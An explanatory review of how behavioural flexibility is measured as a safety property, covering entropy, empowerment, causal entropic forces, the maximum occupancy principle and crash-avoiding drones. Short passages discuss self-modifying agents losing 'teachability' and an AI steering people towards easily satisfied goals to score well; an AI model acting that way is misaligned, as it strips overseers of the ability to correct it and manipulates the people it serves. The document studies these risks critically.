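# Measuring the behavioural flexibility of AI systems as a safety property

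## What behavioural flexibility is and why it might bear on safety

Behavioural flexibility is the number and variety of behaviours that a system can reach from its present state within a specified time. AI safety researchers have tried to measure it in simulated agents in mazes, mobile robots and the language models behind commercial chatbots. Some treat high flexibility as a margin of safety and others as a hazard, partly because they measure different things under similar names.

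A hospital delivery robot might reach a junction where it can turn into any of four corridors, one of which leads to the operating theatres. One inspector could judge the robot's safety from its log, which shows a month of trips to the wards with no collisions and no visits to the theatres. Another could consider what the robot might do next at the junction. The theatre corridor has no lock, so a mistyped destination or a software fault would be enough to put the robot beside a patient in surgery.

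*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines behavioural properties as those based on a system's observed inputs and outputs, and safety as never entering a dangerous state. The two definitions are slightly in tension, because safety also covers runs that could still happen, which a log of past runs does not include. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) base their case on this gap in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, arguing that tests establish what an agent "happens to do now" but leave open what it "can still be made to do later".

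We need a few terms to state the second inspector's question precisely. An agent is a system that repeatedly senses its surroundings and acts on them. A state is the condition of the agent and its surroundings at one moment (robot at the junction, battery full, doors open), and an action is anything the agent can do in that state. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The horizon is how many steps ahead we look. An option is an outcome or behaviour that some available choice would bring about, whether or not anyone makes that choice. The theatre corridor remains an option for the robot even if its policy is never to turn towards the theatres.

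### Counting behaviours in bits

Most measures of flexibility borrow their mathematics from communication engineering, where the same distinction between the actual and the possible arose early. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. He pointed out that a telegraph has to work for every possible selection because its designer cannot know which one will be sent. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, wrote that information in this sense concerns what you could say more than what you do say.

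The unit is the bit. A choice between two equally likely alternatives carries one bit, a choice among four carries two, and a choice among sixteen carries four, since the measure is the logarithm to base 2 of the number of alternatives. When the alternatives are not equally likely, entropy takes over. It is the average uncertainty about which one will occur:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the alternatives and p is the probability of each. If the robot picks its corridor evenly at random, every p is 0.25 and H is 2 bits. Now suppose that a software update leaves it taking the ward corridor with probability 0.97 and each of the other three with probability 0.01. The entropy drops to about 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of alternatives, here 1.18, so by this measure the robot has barely more than one behaviour. The plain count is still four.

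The gap between 1.18 and four matters a good deal for safety. A robot that passes the junction 200 times a day, with a one in a hundred chance of heading for the theatres each time, would do so about twice a day. Entropy weights each behaviour by how often it occurs, but the behaviour that worries a hospital may be a rare one.

Entropy also does not distinguish control from luck. Suppose the floor at the junction is so slippery that the robot slides into a random corridor whichever way it steers. Its destination has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as for a robot that chooses freely, even though it has no control over where it goes. Writing about noisy telegraph lines, Weaver similarly distinguished desirable uncertainty, which comes from the sender's freedom of choice, from undesirable uncertainty, which comes from errors.

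Mutual information removes the luck. It is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, write it as a difference of entropies. With A for the agent's action and S for what its sensors register afterwards, the formula is

I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S|A)

H(S|A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. On a dry floor no uncertainty remains, so a robot that chooses evenly among its actions gets 2 − 0 = 2 bits. On the slippery floor all 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the robot gets 2 − 2 = 0 bits.

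The mutual information still depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose two of the four corridors open into the same ward, and the robot's sensors register only which ward it is in. If the robot chooses evenly among corridors, it reaches the shared ward half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time, which gives a mutual information of 1.5 bits. If it favours the two unshared corridors so that all three wards are equally likely, the mutual information rises to its maximum of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. This maximum is called the channel capacity. In Shannon's example, a teletype with 32 symbols has a capacity of five bits per symbol even when the line carries much less. A robot that always takes the same corridor has a mutual information of zero but a capacity of 1.58 bits, which expresses the difference between the two inspectors numerically. Salge and colleagues define empowerment,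 the best known formal measure in this area, as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings.

None of these quantities measures whether an option is good. Weaver noted that a meaningful message and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. Likewise, a fourth corridor adds the same amount to the total whether it leads to a linen cupboard or an operating table.

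### Four choices behind every measure

Researchers have to make four choices before they can quantify flexibility, and two studies based on different choices may reach opposite results without contradicting each other.

One question in measuring flexibility is whose options to count. If a robot parks across a ward door, it can still use every corridor, but the nurses lose access to one. A measure that counts only the robot's options would show no change, even though the nurses now have fewer.

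A system's behavioural flexibility can also depend on who is steering it. The agent steers through its own policy, a user steers by giving instructions, and a developer can retrain the system or rewrite its code. The same chatbot may give nearly uniform answers on its own, a wider range to a user who searches for unusual wording, and a still wider range to someone who can alter its internal parameters. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list features of AI systems that bear on safety. They distinguish changes a system makes to itself from changes that come from outside, and ask whose orders a digital assistant may take.

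When measuring flexibility, the easiest choice to overlook is what counts as a different behaviour. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026) computed several entropies from the same records of language-model agents, programs that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine. One agent, which drew up study plans, took the same five distinct steps in the same order in every run. Its entropy was 2.32 bits when counted by single actions (five effective alternatives), 2 bits when counted by tools, and zero when counted by whole trajectories, because every run followed the same path. All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could think the agent versatile or completely rigid. The sample was tiny, with three runs in each of two software frameworks, but a larger sample of the same behaviour would give the same figures.

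The remaining choice is the horizon, which is how many steps ahead to count options. One step ahead, a robot with a full battery and one with an almost empty battery have the same four corridors to choose from. Fifty steps ahead, the second robot may have run out of power and have no options left. Longer horizons reveal such differences, but they soon make exact counting impractical, so researchers have to estimate. Four choices at each of ten successive junctions already make 1,048,576 routes.

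### Reasons to keep options open

The idea that a safe system needs many possible responses goes back to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s. W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, expressed the idea mathematically in his law of requisite variety. He described a game played on a table, in which a disturbance determines the row, a regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Suppose that no outcome appears twice in the same column. A regulator that always gives the same reply then produces a different outcome for each disturbance, and it can hold the outcome steady only by changing its reply. With eight possible disturbances and two possible replies, each outcome can cover at most two disturbances, so at least four different outcomes remain. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a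 variety of 3 and the replies a variety of 1, which leaves the outcomes with a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2.

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the general form as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

V is variety on a logarithmic scale, D is the disturbances, R is the regulator's responses, and E is the quantities that must stay within bounds. K is buffering, the part of the disturbance that something passive, such as a tortoise's shell, absorbs. Because nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong, Principia Cybernetica Web advises designers to give a system as much internal variety as they can.

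That advice is stronger than the law supports. Principia Cybernetica Web itself gives the counterexample of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or reducing its random movement. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology and warned that treating it as an empirical truth may lead engineers to miss designs that would work. Ashby had conceded that the law was a matter of logic, since he presented it as a fact about arrangements in a table, which no experiment could overturn. Whether the table fits a particular case remains open. It often does not fit the hospital robot, because stopping is an adequate response to three different disturbances: a spilled drink, a trolley and a running child.

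Where the law applies, a system needs varied responses to keep its results the same. Arigbabu describes a similar pattern as commonly desirable in software agents, with moderate variation in the path and very little in the outcome.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist who became another leading cybernetician, turned the preference for options into an ethical maxim, "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), a lecture to family therapists in Paris, he tied the maxim to responsibility, arguing that people who claim they had no choice are handing responsibility for their acts to someone else. He also held that ethics could only take the form "I shall", never "thou shalt". The maxim's wording as a command fits badly with this, and he later rephrased it as something he himself tried to do. According to *happy 105th birthday heinz* (2016),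 a tribute to him, he meant viable and appropriate alternatives, not arbitrary ones. A count in bits leaves out that distinction. The maxim also doesn't specify whose choices should increase. Salge and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of empowerment and take it to be about the agent's own options.

More recent arguments for flexibility are more specific. One is that flexibility helps a system recover from surprises. A robot with free space around it can swerve, so *C-STEP* (2026) scores the safety of a robot's state by the volume of states the robot can reach from it. Another argument concerns human power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) explores an AI system that aims to preserve and increase that power, and predicts that the system would, among other things, offer people many options without overwhelming them and hesitate before making irreversible changes.

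Wang and colleagues argue that agents able to modify their own learning machinery should preserve "teachability", the capacity to keep absorbing corrections after such modifications. They compare it to braking distance, which gives up some performance so that there is room to respond when something unexpected happens. To illustrate the danger of losing it, they trained a small classifier on synthetic data, stopping one copy after a fixed amount of optimisation and letting another continue. The two copies had nearly the same accuracy (0.917 against 0.915), but when both received the same corrective training, the one that had trained longer gained about 12% less (0.0044 against 0.0050). This is weak evidence, because the reported spread around each gain is several times larger than the difference between them, and Wang and colleagues themselves call the experiment a toy.

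In their argument, "flexibility" can refer to two different things. They want to preserve the options of whoever corrects the agent, and the agent's freedom to edit itself threatens those options. Measures of how much the trainer can change the agent's behaviour and how much the agent can change its own could therefore move in opposite directions in the same system.

### Reasons to close them off

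The simplest argument for restricting behavioural flexibility is that people who work beside a machine need to know roughly what it will do. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) raises the possibility of measuring how unpredictable an AI agent is by its "behavioral entropy", and on this argument a high score would be a warning.

Flexibility also makes a system harder to check. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues count a restricted behavioural range among the features that make a system easier to scrutinise, and they regard creative behaviour as a benefit that brings added risk. They also distinguish systems with a fixed set of tasks from systems with no fixed repertoire. An inspector might be able to check every task in a fixed set.

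Ashby's law supports the same side when the AI system is treated as the disturbance and its human overseers as the regulator. The more things the system might do, the more varied the overseers' possible responses must be, or the more buffering they need, such as a locked door, that works without anyone's attention. Under this law, whether flexibility makes a system safer depends on whether the system is the regulator or the thing that needs regulating, and many AI systems are both.

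Finally, an agent cannot take an action that is unavailable to it, whatever its policy or instructions, and even if it malfunctions. Wang and colleagues accept that hard constraints are often the safest local defence, but object that a constraint only limits what an agent can do now and doesn't guarantee that anyone can still change the agent later. In the hospital, staff can easily provide both protections by locking the theatre corridor and keeping the robot's maintenance port open. This is harder when the option they want to remove may also be needed, for instance when the corridor past the theatres is also the only way round a fire in the wards.

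## Empowerment and path entropy in a maze

Mazes are convenient for testing a measure of flexibility because the options are cells on a grid and anyone can check the count by hand. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire used a maze to introduce empowerment in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted one quantity that an animal or a robot could use to choose between situations when it has no particular task. They took a hint from the board game Othello, where players do well to seek positions that give them many possible moves. But they counted the results that an agent can bring about and tell apart, rather than its moves, because an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has no influence.

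### Counting the cells within reach

Klyubin and colleagues define the empowerment of a state as a channel capacity:

E = max I(S; A)

Here A is a sequence of n actions, S is what the agent's sensors register after the last action, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on such sequences, so the result does not depend on the agent's own policy. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

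In a deterministic world, where each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, empowerment depends only on how many sensor states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) prove in *Empowerment*. As on the dry hospital floor, H(S|A) is zero, so the mutual information equals H(S). Entropy is greatest when all outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can make them so by picking one action sequence for each reachable outcome and choosing among those sequences with equal probability. With N reachable sensor states, the empowerment is log₂ N.

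In an open grid of 5 by 5 cells, an agent senses its position and can move north, south, east or west or stay put. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. There are 25 possible sequences of two actions. From the centre these lead to only 13 different cells (the centre, its four neighbours and eight cells two moves away), so the two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. From a corner the agent can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits.

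The original maze was a 10 by 10 grid with walls between some of the cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent could end up in two cells, to 2.32 bits in the open, where it could end up in five. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 reachable cells. The cells with the highest ten-step empowerment were mostly those with the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze. This was promising because calculating empowerment requires knowledge of only the surroundings, while calculating average distance requires a map of the whole maze. But Salge and colleagues warn that nobody has worked out when a local count will reflect the global layout, and that counterexamples are easy to construct.

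Suppose the centre cell throws the agent into one of the four neighbouring cells at random, whatever the agent does. As on the slippery hospital floor, the outcome of one step has an entropy of 2 bits and the empowerment is zero. A measure based on outcome entropy alone would rate this cell almost as highly as an ordinary one, which has an outcome entropy of 2.32 bits.

### When actions are unreliable

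Counting cells no longer works when actions sometimes go wrong, because an outcome the agent reaches by luck should count for less than one it can reach at will. Researchers instead use an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published in 1972. It searches for the mix of actions that maximizes the mutual information.

An agent might have three actions. "Left" always takes it to the left cell, "right" always takes it to the right cell, and "jump" takes it to either cell with equal probability.

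1. Give each action the same probability, here 1/3. Other starting values work too, but none may be zero, since the algorithm cannot bring back an action that starts at zero.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur. Here each cell has probability 1/2.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes stand out from that background: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)]. Left and right each score 1 bit, and jump scores 0.
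4. Average the scores, weighting each by the probability of its action. This is the current estimate of empowerment, 0.67 bits.
5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Left and right rise to 0.4 each, and jump falls to 0.2.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat until the estimate stops changing.

The successive estimates are 0.67, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.94 bits, approaching 1 bit as the probability of jumping falls towards zero. One bit is the correct value because the agent can reliably bring about two different outcomes. In a deterministic world, a single update is enough. From the centre of the 5-by-5 grid, five of the 25 sequences return to it, and the update lowers the share of those five until all 13 destinations are equally likely.

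*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) extended the method to continuous quantities, such as the angle of a pole, by randomly sampling outcomes. The computation in each round grows with the square of the number of action sequences, and with five actions that number grows fivefold with every extra step. Salge and colleagues describe a shortcut that keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from where those end.

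Most of these calculations also assume that the agent picks its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing the results. An agent that can observe and adjust as it goes may have more control in a noisy world, so the published figures can be too low.

An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows about its situation. Suppose a robot's left and right controls are swapped on half of all days. If the robot cannot tell which kind of day it is, steering left is equally likely to take it either way, and its empowerment is zero. If it can tell, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues report the general result that extra knowledge of the context never lowers average empowerment. A robot can therefore gain options by learning, with no change to its body or its building, so an empowerment figure that an inspector computed last month may be out of date.

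### What an agent can do and what it does

Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later sensor readings under the policy the agent actually follows. It cannot exceed empowerment and is often much lower. An agent on the 5-by-5 grid that always moves north has an effective empowerment of zero in every cell. An agent that picks each action at random has an effective empowerment over two steps of 3.54 bits from the centre and 2.11 bits from a corner, compared with empowerment of 3.70 and 2.58 bits.

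The gap can be far wider. Jung and colleagues describe an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If the agent chooses evenly, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit, but the empowerment is 1 bit because the agent can reach two distinct states. They also analyse a world of three states, one of which is a trap. From a state with two real choices, empowerment stays at two effective alternatives however far ahead they look. Under random actions, the figure falls from 2 alternatives over one step to 1.14 over five, because most of the longer sequences end in the trap.

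Jung and colleagues prefer the maximum because it picks out the rare action that matters. A safety inspector has reason to want both figures, because either can change without the other. Training the hospital robot never to turn towards the operating theatres may change its effective empowerment but not its empowerment. If the robot never went that way, locking the corridor lowers only its empowerment. Effective empowerment is easier to obtain for complicated systems, such as language-model agents that browse the web, because researchers can estimate it from records of the agent's actions.

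### Causal entropic forces

Another approach counts whole trajectories. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed it as physics, with no separate notion of a sensor or a choice. They define the causal path entropy of a starting state as

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

where x(0) is the start, x(t) is a path lasting a time τ, and the integral runs over all possible paths. The constant k_B (Boltzmann's constant) only sets the units. They then imagine a force that pushes the system in whichever direction this entropy rises fastest:

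F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀

T_c sets the strength of the push, and τ plays the part of the horizon.

If an agent starts at the centre of the grid and chooses among its five actions with equal probability, all 25 two-step paths are different and equally likely, so the path entropy is log₂ 25, or 4.64 bits. From a corner it is only 2.96 bits, because blocked moves leave the agent in place. A force towards higher path entropy would push the agent out of the corner.

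| Two steps on the 5-by-5 grid | From the centre | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable cells | 13 | 6 |
| Empowerment | 3.70 bits | 2.58 bits |
| Effective empowerment, random policy | 3.54 bits | 2.11 bits |
| Effective empowerment, always moving north | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Path entropy of a random walk | 4.64 bits | 2.96 bits |

Unlike empowerment, path entropy requires randomness. If a system and its surroundings are fully deterministic, only one path follows from each starting state, so the path entropy is zero everywhere and the force vanishes.

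Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force on four simple systems. A particle moved to the middle of its box. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and kept it there, though the force acted only on the cart. They explain that an upright pole can easily fall to any other angle, so it has more possible futures than a hanging one. A disc used a smaller disc to knock a third one out of a tube, and two discs pulled on a string together to bring an object within reach. The behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the pole, the force had to be stronger than the energy needed to lift it, and the horizon had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

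Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reports that Wissner-Gross called the idea "a grand unified theory of intelligence". It also reports that the computer scientist Jeff Clune had reservations and wanted to understand the mechanism better. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* presented the theory as an explanation of how a world-dominating superintelligence might arise.

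Clune had asked a good question about the mechanism. Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment* that in the simpler examples the force as defined should be zero. When the next state depends only on the present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the average uncertainties of its steps. On the grid, one random step carries 2.32 bits in the open, 1.92 at an edge and 1.37 in a corner, so the sum depends on where the wanderer starts. In the simulations by Wissner-Gross and Freer, however, the random kicks are equally large everywhere. Each step therefore adds the same amount of entropy, so the total is the same from any starting point and moving in any direction does not increase it.

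Walls might make the theory work, as they do on the grid, and the derivation by Wissner-Gross and Freer gives zero probability to paths that leave the allowed region. Kappen replies that the collisions in all their examples are elastic, so the particle bounces off without losing energy and the entropy does not change. In continuous time the entropy becomes infinite, and a workable version would have to compare the system with a reference process, which Wissner-Gross and Freer do not specify. Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool and string puzzles, but not the box or the pole. In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) also objects, calling the claim that the force maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true".

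Something in the software did swing the pole upright, so Kappen disputes the explanation more than the behaviour. But anyone who wants to use path entropy as a safety measure needs the formula itself to produce the result, which is in doubt here.

### The maximum occupancy principle

The maximum occupancy principle, which a group in Barcelona published in 2024, puts the agent and its choices back into path entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that an agent's goal is to take as wide a variety of paths as it can, and that food and other rewards are only means of staying on the move. The value of a state s under a policy is

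V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the agent's next action, and the second is the uncertainty about where that action will take it. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, acts as a soft horizon, with values closer to 1 giving the distant future more weight. The weights α and β set the balance between varied actions and unpredictable results, and only their ratio affects the best policy.

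They derive the use of entropy from a few axioms about how much an agent should gain by taking a path that has probability p. The gain must be greater for less probable paths and change smoothly with p. It must also be additive, so the expected gain from a two-step path is the expected gain from the first step plus that from the second. The only function that meets these conditions is −k ln p, for some positive k, and its average is the entropy. The derivation justifies using entropy only if one already wants an agent to occupy as many paths as possible.

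Small changes to the formula also matter. Instead of rewarding entropy, many machine learning systems use a similar-looking reward for staying close to a default policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that when the default is to choose evenly among all available actions, this reward removes any preference for states with more actions.

Absorbing states, which an agent can never leave, have a value of zero because the only available action is to stay, so neither the action nor its result is ever uncertain. No state can be worth less, so the agent avoids absorbing states without any instruction to survive. Empowerment has the same effect if all of a dead agent's actions are treated as having the same result, as Klyubin and colleagues suggest, which brings its empowerment to zero. The occupancy formula gives a dead agent zero value only if the modeller removes every action except staying.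 A paralysed agent that could still press five buttons, none of them connected to anything, would keep its full action entropy.

The agent also always has some chance of entering a trap, because the principle rewards variety at every step and its best policy gives some probability to every available action. Suppose an agent stands at a doorway with two moves. One leads into a trap, and the other leads through a one-way door onto an endless grid with five moves available in every cell. If β is zero, the odds in favour of the grid under the best policy are 5 to the power γ/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, that is about two million to one. With γ at 0.5, it is only five to one, so the agent walks into the trap one time in six. If even one such mistake is unacceptable, someone has to remove the action that leads into the trap.

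In one simulation, an agent lived in four rooms with food in a corner of each and starved if its energy ran out. The occupancy agent visited every location unless there was very little food, and when its energy ran low it headed to the food with almost no variation. An agent rewarded for staying alive and eating spent most of its time near one food source, and a random walker starved before it had seen much. In another simulation, a mouse had to lure a cat away from the mouse's food by circling an obstacle. The occupancy mouse circled about equally often in both directions, while a mouse rewarded for survival went clockwise 90 per cent of the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added enough random actions to the reward-seeking agents that both kinds lived equally long on average, so the occupancy agents behaved more variably for the same survival time.

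They then made one of the four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it jumped to a random neighbouring cell whatever action it took. The room is a larger version of the cell with zero empowerment. Occupancy agents with β above zero were drawn to it, more strongly as β grew. Far-sighted ones spent less time there because they could not count on getting out to eat.

The same preference explains a result that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe as a basic form of altruism. An agent could open or close a fence that confined its pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was zero, and almost always when β equalled α. But the pet moved at random, and the agent gained from the unpredictability of the pet's position, so it would have done the same for a robot vacuum cleaner that moved at random.

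A direct comparison with empowerment is more informative for safety. In the four rooms, an agent that always moved towards higher five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. In a cart-and-pole task, an empowerment agent held the pole nearly upright with constant small corrections, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side within the 36 degrees allowed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues count the predictability of empowerment agents as a fault because they want to explain why animals behave so variably, but it looks more like a virtue for someone who has to work next to the machine. The empowerment agent kept many options open but used few of them, so in these simulations having options did not conflict with behaving predictably.

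### Sensors and horizons

The choice of sensors strongly affects measured empowerment. In an experiment on an open grid, Klyubin and colleagues put a box in one cell and computed five-step empowerment around it. When the agent could push the box and sense where it was, empowerment ranged from 5.93 bits far from the box to 7.79 bits near it, because different routes to the same cell left the box in different places. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor readings but still let the agent push it, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere.

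Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv deliberately defined what an agent does by what the agent itself perceives, so that they would not have to describe the outside world. *Empowerment*, their companion paper from 2005, gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The results differ if you feel your hands, but not if you look only at the page. This definition makes sense for a theory of how animals find their way. In a hospital, though, a robot that can knock over drip stands it cannot sense gains no empowerment from that ability. An inspector would do better to compute the capacity from the robot's actions to the things that patients and staff care about, which is a different quantity.

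Short and long horizons both cause problems. Klyubin and colleagues state that the measure detects only features of the environment that the agent's actions can reach within the horizon. On the 5-by-5 grid, a lever three moves away that opened a second grid would add nothing to two-step empowerment. A short horizon also misses slow consequences, such as a robot leaving a tap running that might flood a ward an hour later. A measure with a one-minute horizon would not detect the flood.

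Empowerment also stops being useful when the horizon is too long. Within eight steps, an agent on the 5-by-5 grid can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is 4.64 bits everywhere and no longer favours the centre over a corner. Very detailed sensors can have the same effect. If the agent's readings include a record of all its past actions, every sequence of actions counts as a separate outcome wherever it starts. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do and know everything has no reason to prefer one place to another. They leave open how to choose a suitable horizon. For safety work, it seems sensible to report empowerment at several horizons, including one at least as long as the slowest harm of concern takes to develop.

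### Options that nobody wants

Empowerment gives the same credit to every distinguishable outcome, as Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge. If an agent can produce a flash of light that its eyes can see, maximising empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, whether or not the flash is any use. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), written for a weekend research competition on human agency, makes the objection more sharply with the example of somebody who receives a million new ways to make themselves suffer and is no better off.

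Some evidence, however, suggests that empowerment can pick out places that matter to a task. Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid with four possible pick-up and drop-off points. They gave the taxi no goal, but empowerment still rose around the waiting passenger and, once the passenger was on board, around the destination, because the taxi could do something there that it could not do elsewhere. The example somewhat favours the measure, since nearly everything the taxi could change was part of its job. If the world had also contained a thousand switches connected only to their own indicator lights, empowerment would have risen far more around the switches than around the passenger.

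*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* also objects that counting reachable states treats luck and ignorance as control. A person who cannot solve a Rubik's cube can still, in principle, turn it into any of its arrangements. Channel capacity partly addresses this by discounting noise, but a cube is deterministic, so empowerment over enough moves is very high whether or not the person knows how to solve it.

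The proposed remedy is to weight options by the chance that someone will turn out to want them. Let U be a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how good it is, and let p(U) be the probability that U will prove to be the right one. The score of a state is

Σ p(U) × E[U, if the agent aims at U]

Waiting is worthwhile here because the agent learns which U applies before pursuing it. Suppose a box belongs either on the left or on the right, with equal probability, and is worth 1 in the correct place and 0 in the wrong one. An agent that maximises the average of the two goals has no reason to wait, and can expect 0.5 if it pushes the box now. An agent that keeps the box in the middle until it learns the correct side can expect 1. The AI researcher Alexander Turner's measure POWER likewise averages how well an agent could do over many possible goals.

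On the 5-by-5 grid, if each of the 25 cells is equally likely to be the goal, the centre scores 13/25 over two steps and a corner scores 6/25. Empowerment ranks them in the same order. If the only plausible goals are that corner and the two cells beside it, the corner scores 1 and the centre scores 0.

The 2023 proposal includes a similar reversal, based on the box-pushing game Sokoban. A person cannot get a box out of a corner, and a helper that will be active for only five steps can push it into either a large room or a corridor. The person could later move the box to 8 spots from the room, but to only 2 or 3 from the corridor. A helper that counted options would therefore choose the room. But the places where the person wants the box are in the corridor, and the person can never move it there from the room.

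The difficulty is finding p. An AI system that can influence what people come to want could steer them towards goals that are easy to satisfy, and then score well for satisfying them. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* suggests limiting how fast p may change, perhaps to a fixed number of bits per year, and starting with a wide spread of goals to avoid ruling out the right one. However, the more goals p includes, the more credit an agent gets for options that nobody will ever want.

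## Mobile robots that keep room to avoid a crash

A moving robot needs space to brake or swerve, so crash avoidance is the clearest case for treating behavioural flexibility as a form of safety. Some researchers reward a robot for keeping many places within reach. Control engineers usually work out which situations make a crash unavoidable and keep the robot out of them.

### Two tunnels

An early experiment gave a simulated agent a choice between a short, tight route and a longer, roomier one. Zhao, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2019), in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, put a ball of radius 1 in a 20-by-20 box with a thick wall across it. Two tunnels led through the wall, and the narrower one was closer to the goal. The ball could move up to 0.5 units in each direction per step. It learned by trial and error to collect the reward

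R = 1_goal + β × E(s)

The first term is 1 when the ball reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. E(s) is the ball's five-step empowerment at position s, and β is the weight given to empowerment.

Empowerment was low in the narrow tunnel because the walls often cut the ball's moves short. The tunnel was also 10 units long, so a ball in the middle could not get out within five steps. As Zhao and colleagues raised β, the trained agent chose the wider tunnel more often, although it then took longer to reach the goal.

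They argued that a state with many reachable futures is intrinsically safe, because the agent can act to prevent the bad ones. The experiment did not test this, since nothing in the box could harm the ball. If the ball hit a wall, the simulator put it back at the nearest surface and the run continued. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, described the same experiment, also without counting collisions. The experiment is best read as an early sign that designers can use a single parameter to trade speed for room to manoeuvre.

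### Replacing bits with volume

In *C-STEP*, Guihlerme Daubt and Adrian Redder apply a similar idea to simulated robots that can crash. They first had to redefine empowerment, because the usual definition gives an infinite value for a robot that moves smoothly and without noise.

Suppose such a robot can stop anywhere along a strip of floor one metre long. It can reach 100 distinguishable positions if its sensors resolve centimetres, which gives an empowerment of 6.6 bits, and 1,000 if they resolve millimetres, which gives 10.0 bits. With perfect sensors, empowerment is unlimited for this strip and also for one 25 centimetres long, so it no longer measures which position leaves the robot more room.

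However, the gap between the two strips is 2 bits at any resolution. Daubt and Redder make use of this by adding a little noise, equally strong in every state. The channel capacity then becomes the largest possible entropy of the robot's next state minus a constant that depends only on the noise. The constant doesn't affect which states score higher, so they drop it. Just as empowerment on the grid was the logarithm of the number of reachable cells, what remains here is the logarithm of the volume within reach:

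E_T(x) = log λ(R_T,free(x))

Here x is the robot's current state, including its velocity, and T is the horizon in seconds. R_T,free(x) is the set of states the robot can reach at time T without hitting anything, and λ is the volume of that set.

To estimate the volume, they simulate many random sequences of control inputs (150 in the drone experiment, each lasting one second). They draw a convex boundary around all the endpoints, do the same for each cluster of endpoints from runs that crashed, and subtract the crashed volume from the total. A drone flying fast towards a wall therefore scores lower than one hovering in the same place. If the runs are too long, all of them may crash, and if they are too short, the estimate is a poor measure of danger. They suggest making each run as long as the robot needs to stop from its top speed.

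The robot's reward multiplies progress on the task by room to manoeuvre:

r(x) = r_d(x) × log(c λ(R_T,free(x)))

The task reward r_d is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance. A smaller coefficient c makes the robot more cautious. If the reachable volume halves from 4 units to 2, the natural logarithm of c times the volume falls from 3.69 to 3.00 when c is 10, a loss of about a fifth, and from 0.69 to zero when c is 0.5.

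The reward turns negative when the volume drops below 1/c (the paper gives c, but the formula implies 1/c). In a space this cramped, moving closer to the target makes the reward more negative, because r_d multiplies a negative number. The formula therefore suits a target in open space better than a charging dock in a narrow alcove.

### What the drones did

Daubt and Redder first repeated the choice between a short, narrow route and a long, wide one, but this time a run ended whenever the agent crashed. The agent with an ordinary navigation reward took the narrow route and crashed more often than the agent with the empowerment reward, which took the wide one.

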